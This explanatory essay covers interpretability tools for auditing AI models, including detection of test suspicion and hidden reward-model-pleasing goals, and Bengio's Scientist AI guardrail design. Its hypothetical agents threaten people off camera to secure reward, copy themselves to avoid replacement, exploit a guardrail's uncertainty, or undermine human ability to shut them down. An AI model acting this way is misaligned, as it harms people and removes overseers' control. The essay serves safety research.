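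One way to check a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the tool's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference between them. With a strong enough push, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd, so the description had captured only part of the plan.

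Researchers can also check whether a description leads to something they can confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before any Russian appeared in its answer, the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in their original languages.

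It is harder to check a description of something nobody can observe, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead tested whether the descriptions changed as one would expect. According to Dubach, the tool reported such suspicions in 26% of transcripts from a standard programming test and in under 1% of ordinary conversations. It also reported them less often when the researchers made artificial scenarios more realistic. The tool evidently detects something related to suspicion, but any particular report could still be wrong.

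Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to automated auditors to investigate the model with the hidden preference for pleasing reward models. These auditors could find the cause of its behaviour without seeing the training data, which the human teams had relied on. Dubach puts their success rate at only 12 to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate for auditors with other tools.

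The tool takes in a whole activation and produces several paragraphs about it, rather than reading beliefs one at a time. An engineer might similarly look through all the household robot's snapshots and summarise them. A person can therefore name some of what a network represents even if nobody can separate it from the rest.

In December 2026, Lindsey said that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to account for all of a network's mechanisms, which had proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. It has found that translating a network's activity into text is tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from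 reverse-engineering networks to solving particular safety problems.

### What a perfect reading would leave out

Even with better tools, an auditor would get different information about different kinds of agents. The table applies to an auditor who reads everything listed in the second column without error.

| World model | What an auditor could read | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
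| AIXI's programs | The goal, and the probability of any sequence of observations and rewards | What the agent's plans would do to things it doesn't observe |
| Bayesian network with named variables | The probability of each variable, and which variables the goal depends on | Whether the variables refer to what their names suggest |
| Neural network | The concepts and claims active at a given moment | Goals that aren't active, and how the agent would apply its concepts to new cases |

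AIXI's goal is written in its formula, so an auditor can know the goal without reading any of AIXI's beliefs. Predicting how AIXI will collect its reward is harder. If Bob controls the reward button, the auditor could see that AIXI expects images of Bob pressing it. But if AIXI plans to threaten Bob's family off camera, the threat would be represented only in the workings of its programs, in formats that no general method can decode.

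Even the goal would be hard to read if AIXI had a general utility function instead of reward. A function on histories can encode an estimate of how many diamonds exist. An auditor given that function as a vast table of histories and numbers would have an exact description of the agent's goal, but might never notice that it was about diamonds.

A Bayesian network makes this much easier. The auditor can see whether the goal depends on the diamond variable or the camera variable, and calculate whether the agent would put up a screen. But the network can't establish the connection between the diamond variable and real diamonds. Chalmers discusses this as a general difficulty for thought logging. On a popular view in philosophy, two systems that are identical inside can have beliefs about different things if their surroundings differ. He suggests that a log could include facts about the surroundings,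 or use descriptions that don't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". In the earlier example of two networks for finding diamonds, the auditor could replace the label "diamond" with "whatever gets a yes from the camera 90% of the time and from the scale 70%". That description doesn't assume that the variable tracks diamonds, and the auditor can test it on a real one.

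With a neural network, the auditor doesn't know in advance where the goal is, or whether it is in any one place. An auditor with a perfect log of the network's active thoughts could identify the AI that makes diamonds for the sake of pi, if it thought about pi while the auditor was watching. The log would not be enough to identify the robot that would copy itself if it learned about a replacement. The auditor would have to tell the robot about a replacement, or understand its mechanism well enough to predict what it would do.

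A goal that an auditor reads correctly can still cover the wrong cases. The entry "Goal: keep weapons out of the building" could be accurate even for the security robot with the strange concept of a weapon. The auditor would discover how that concept differs from the ordinary one only by asking about many objects or watching what the robot confiscates.

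## Can a predictor be built to answer in explicit statements?

Auditors struggle to turn a network's activity into sentences partly because nobody trained the network to express its information in sentences. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train one to do so. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing the Scientist AI, a system that takes a sentence about the world and returns the probability that it is true. Its questions and answers would be propositions that people can name, whatever the network's internal structure.

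### Variables with sentences for names

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the world with a vast number of true-or-false variables, each named by a sentence, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" can't name a variable because it can't be true or false, and neither can "Red is the best color", which they treat as expressing a preference. Adding context turns both into usable statements, such as "Yoshua prefers red to other colours".

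Nearly all the training text would go through a similar step, called contextualisation. If a web page claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset would record that this page made the claim on a certain date. The record is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements would enter the data as plain facts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with flat-Earth pages. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claim, but this system would mainly learn more about the people who make it.

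The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would give to a statement y in a context x after seeing all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n).

D_n is the dataset of n records, and P₀ is a prior over causal models. Like AIXI's weights, the prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, but its models' variables are named with sentences, much as in Arbital's transparent prior. Nobody could calculate the posterior P_n exactly, so a neural network learns an estimate of it, Q(y | x). The training objective is zero only if Q matches P_n on every question.

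Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers don't depend on the effects of giving them. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading. They also prove that, with enough training, Q will almost never be nearly certain when P_n isn't, but the proof assumes that Q converges to P_n on almost all the questions people ask.

A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might explain what the system has read. When the system reads that someone claimed x, the Explainer must propose x itself as one possible explanation. The network then has to give x a probability, even on subjects such as history, where almost all the data are things people have said.

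### One question, from source to answer

Suppose a maintenance engineer's report of 4 March reads "The motion sensor in vault 3 works", and someone asks the system whether the sensor works. Contextualisation turns the report into "The engineer wrote on 4 March that the motion sensor in vault 3 works". The vault's door log is a direct measurement, so the system takes it as fact that the engineer was inside for two minutes.

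The Explainer has to propose "the sensor works", and it also proposes "the engineer skipped the inspection". Suppose that 70% of such sensors work, that an engineer who inspects one always reports the truth, and that an engineer who skips the inspection always writes that the sensor works. The short visit makes it 90% likely that the engineer skipped the inspection, and the favourable report raises this to about 93%. The system samples many combinations of the explanatory statements and averages the resulting probabilities that the sensor works. In 93% of the samples the engineer skipped the inspection, so the report carries no information and the probability is 70%. In the other 7% the sensor certainly works, which brings the average to about 72%. If the engineer had stayed for an hour, and a skipped inspection were only 10% likely before the report was considered, the answer would be 96%.

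Before releasing the answer, the system consults its guardrail, which uses the same predictor to estimate the risk of a harmful event H. In this case, H might be "someone breaks into vault 3 this month". The guardrail calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release the answer)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold it)),

where c is the context, including who is asking, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system gives no prediction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the question comes from an anonymous stranger. If withholding the answer leaves a 0.005 chance of a break-in and releasing it raises this to 0.02, Δ is about 1.4 and the stranger gets nothing. If the vault's owner asks, the answer may lead to a repair and lower the risk, so the system releases it.

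Giving an answer can change whether it is correct. Suppose the owner asks how likely the sensor is to work next week, and will have it repaired if the answer is below 0.8. If the system answers 0.72, the owner has the sensor repaired and the chance rises to 0.99. If it answers 0.99, nobody repairs the sensor and the chance stays at 0.72, so no answer is correct once the owner has acted on it. Other questions have several answers that would each prove correct if given, as when voters will elect whichever candidate a trusted system predicts. A predictor that chose among these answers would be choosing the winner. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to ordinary code outside the network, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit.

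### What the safety theorem proves

The predictor is meant to have no preference about what its answers cause, so its training must never reward it for their consequences. This rules out reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results. The formal version of this requirement, consequence-invariance, is roughly that training must treat equally likely futures alike.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves left or right along a line, depending partly on the system's predictions. A predictor that treats left and right as mirror images can't steer the point towards +5 from both sides. It could still steer the point towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't exclude every goal. The design requires this symmetry only of the training process, so a network can still break it through its mistakes, and almost certainly will at the start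 of training.

The theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering anything. The theorem states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by grouping all possible predictors into narrow bands according to how far they are from the training target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when networks start with random weights. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R is one in a trillion and C is a million, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

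The proof is short because it assumes that C is finite and adds up the bands. The main argument is about why both numbers should be small. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that need many coordinated mistakes, such as a chatbot gradually damaging the mental health of 100 users. If this required the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages per user, and it missed each one independently with probability 0.01, the chance of missing them all would be 10^(−20,000). Training doesn't reward harm, so it should have no particular tendency to produce such patterns of mistakes.

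These figures are meant to be illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But in this example, one misunderstood phrase, such as "emotional dependence", might cause a network to make the same mistake in all 10,000 messages. Nobody can calculate C or R directly for a real network. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors in a band, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small.

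The theorem also defines danger by the ideal reasoner's probabilities, not by actual outcomes, so a predictor that ignores a hazard counts as safe if nothing in the data reveals that hazard. Even the ideal reasoner's guardrail might allow many answers that are harmless individually but harmful together, so the designers need a separate argument that the guardrail is adequate. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people.

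### Statements outside, a network inside

No algorithm yet exists for turning sources into statements. Bengio and colleagues specify what one must achieve but not how. Some cases will be difficult, since even a sensor reading can be treated as a fact about the world only if the sensor works.

The statements also need the right meanings. "The sensor works" could come to mean "a competent inspector would say that the sensor works", since the two nearly always agree in the training data. This is another form of the human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues expect evidence beyond the wording to anchor the meaning. The meaning has to fit the statement's paraphrases and translations, the statements that contradict it, measurements, and what many different people have said. A single fact can explain many of these records, so a network that learned a different meaning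 would need a more complicated account of the data.

This is a good reason to expect the ordinary meaning when evidence is plentiful, but a weaker one in the case of the perfect theft from the vault, because no record distinguishes "the diamond is there" from "any investigator would conclude that the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues say they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They suggest testing whether a trained system gives consistent answers when someone rewords or translates a question, and whether it distinguishes a claim from a report of that claim.

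The predictor's questions and answers are explicit statements, but a neural network computes the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the causal model of the world as implicit in the network, and the Explainer states the parts relevant to a question. In the vault example, a person could read the suggestion that the engineer skipped the inspection and check it against other evidence. But the network also produced the 93%, and no statement describes how. The system may also answer directly, without using the Explainer.

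So the Scientist AI would have nameable propositions in its interface, but not necessarily separable beliefs. An engineer could ask it where Henry's car keys are, or put "the keys are not in the refrigerator" into x and ask what follows. But the engineer couldn't remove the information about where the keys are by deleting a sentence, because the AI's weights wouldn't contain a list of sentences. Its answers also wouldn't be perfectly consistent, although training would penalise inconsistency. For example, it might give "the sensor works" a probability of 0.72 and "the sensor does not work" a probability of 0.35.

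Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, but their safety argument doesn't require finding them. They argue that if hidden beliefs led to a harmful plan, the plan would have to appear either in the Explainer's statements or in a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and they expect such patterns to be rare.

### Is a sentence enough to state a harm?

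A designer with this predictor could specify a goal in a sentence. To make diamonds, the system would choose the action a with the highest value of Q("there is a diamond in the box" | do(a)). Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans to build agents in much this way, by asking how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would have the same alignment failures as other agents.

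In one such failure, a hard search would find the predictor's mistakes, as it did with the vault's classifier. Bengio proposes that the predictor also estimate how reliable each answer is, and that developers train the agent and guardrail together so the agent doesn't learn to exploit the guardrail's uncertainty. The safety theorem doesn't cover such agents.

Avoiding a harm is less demanding than maximising a good. Bengio and colleagues say that a description of harm that could withstand optimisation might by itself solve the alignment problem. They say theirs needn't be perfect, because only the guardrail uses it. One of their examples of harm is the event that the system has meaningfully reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down, though "meaningfully" leaves a lot to interpretation.

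A true-or-false variable has no middle value for borderline cases, so the predictor has to treat vagueness as uncertainty about what the sentence means. Bengio thinks this makes the guardrail more cautious. Suppose H is "a user suffers", and the predictor gives a 50% chance that a few sleepless nights count as suffering. One possible answer would raise the chance of sleepless nights or worse from 0.01 to 0.3, but leave the chance of anything worse at 0.01. The probability of H rises from 0.01 to about 0.16, so Δ is 2.9 and the system withholds the answer.

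Vagueness can also make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose the service has many users, and "suffers" might mean either severe mental illness or any distress at all. On the second meaning, some user will almost certainly suffer whatever the system does.

| Meaning of "a user suffers" | Probability if withheld | Probability if released | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental illness | 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
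| Any distress | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Even odds of each | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block this answer if H were known to mean severe illness. Because the meaning of H is uncertain, the guardrail lets the answer through. The designer could prevent this by applying the rule to each possible meaning separately, but would need a list of the meanings.

Moral claims are a further difficulty. Contextualisation makes it possible to record that someone said torture is wrong without deciding whether it is. But the arguments for the predictor's accuracy cover only statements that are definitely true or false, and Bengio and colleagues don't assume that moral claims are. A designer therefore has to describe harms in other terms, such as injuries or deaths, and decide which harms matter. The guardrail also depends on silence being the safe choice, which might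 not be true if a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

### World models in a formal language

Other researchers want the world model itself to consist of explicit statements. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio and others proposed guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will meet the specification, perhaps with a stated probability. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea.

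In such a system, the designer can read the statements that the proof relies on, change one assumption, such as how fast a door closes, and run the proof again. This offers more than the Scientist AI's interface, because the system uses the explicit statements to derive its results, not just to report them.

However, Bengio now argues that such programmes need a formula that returns 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, and that nobody can write one for situations that involve people and society. He proposes describing harm in ordinary language and accepting a small probability of failure instead of requiring a proof.

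The objection is much stronger for suffering than for diamonds. A formula can require a certain crystal of carbon to stay inside the vault, and many engineering systems have equally definite safety limits. But a proof shows only that the formula holds in the model. If the model doesn't allow for a thief who swaps the diamond for glass, the system could prove that the diamond is safe while someone is stealing it.

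### Beliefs attached to a knowledge graph

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes combining explicit statements with probabilities. It starts with a knowledge graph, a database of three-part statements such as "order 42, delivery due, today", in which each item is identified by a web address. An ordinary knowledge graph either contains a statement or doesn't. Soru would attach a probability to each statement, update the probabilities on new evidence, and add a model of how actions change the graph.

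Definitions in the graph limit which probabilities are allowed. If every cup is a container, "this is a cup" can't be more probable than "this is a container". Suppose a vision system assigns 0.9 to the first statement and 0.6 to the second. A correction step would replace these with the nearest consistent pair, which could be 0.75 for both.

Soru's main example is a security camera that records someone carrying a box at the gate at 22:04. The footage doesn't show whether the visitor is a thief or a courier, so the agent combines beliefs from separate sources, including local burglary rates, the carrier's delivery hours and the household's own orders. Suppose that, before considering the visitor's appearance, a delivery is six times as likely as a theft and a social visit is three times as likely. A courier has a 0.5 chance of looking like the person in the footage, and a thief or a friend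 has a 0.1 chance. The probability of theft is then about 3%. If the household cancels its order and a delivery becomes only a fifth as likely as a theft, the probability of theft rises to 20%. This rise comes from a change to a single stored belief, which the agent's owner can identify.

These beliefs would be separable and nameable, but keeping them all would take a lot of storage. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 1,000 objects, ten million statements are possible. A table of the probability of each statement given each other statement would have 10¹⁴ entries, and conditioning on pairs of statements would take 10²¹. Soru hopes to leave most entries empty and estimate them when needed from similar ones, for example from the habits of people in a neighbouring age group. Another open problem is deciding when two identifiers refer to the same thing.

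Soru also conjectures that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless their knowledge takes the form of propositions with stable identities and consistent probabilities, but he presents no experiments to support this. The transformers that learned to track five hidden processes separately are some evidence that an explicit database isn't needed, because they organised their knowledge without one. Soru allows that language models may already contain parts of such a structure, but argues that an explicit version would be easier to audit and share.

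### What would it cost?

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments with a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help it train and evaluate the main components. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

The effect on predictive performance is therefore unknown. Bengio and colleagues argue that the new format loses no information, because asking about statements of the form "the next word is …" recovers an ordinary language model's predictions. This shows that the system could in principle predict text as well as a language model, but not that it would learn to do so with the same amount of training.

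Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for current models, because the networks and the raw data would be the same. He thinks explicit reasoning could even make the system more capable. A company that used the system to monitor an equally capable agent would have to train two models, roughly doubling the computing cost. Giving up reinforcement learning could also leave the system worse at practical tasks such as using websites. To compensate, Bengio proposes training it on records of what other agents did and what happened next.

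LawZero could save money by starting from an existing language model and training it further on contextualised data. Bengio thinks this is worth trying and hopes it will make models measurably more honest. But the mathematical guarantees would not apply, because they depend on starting from a random network that has not learned to imitate people.
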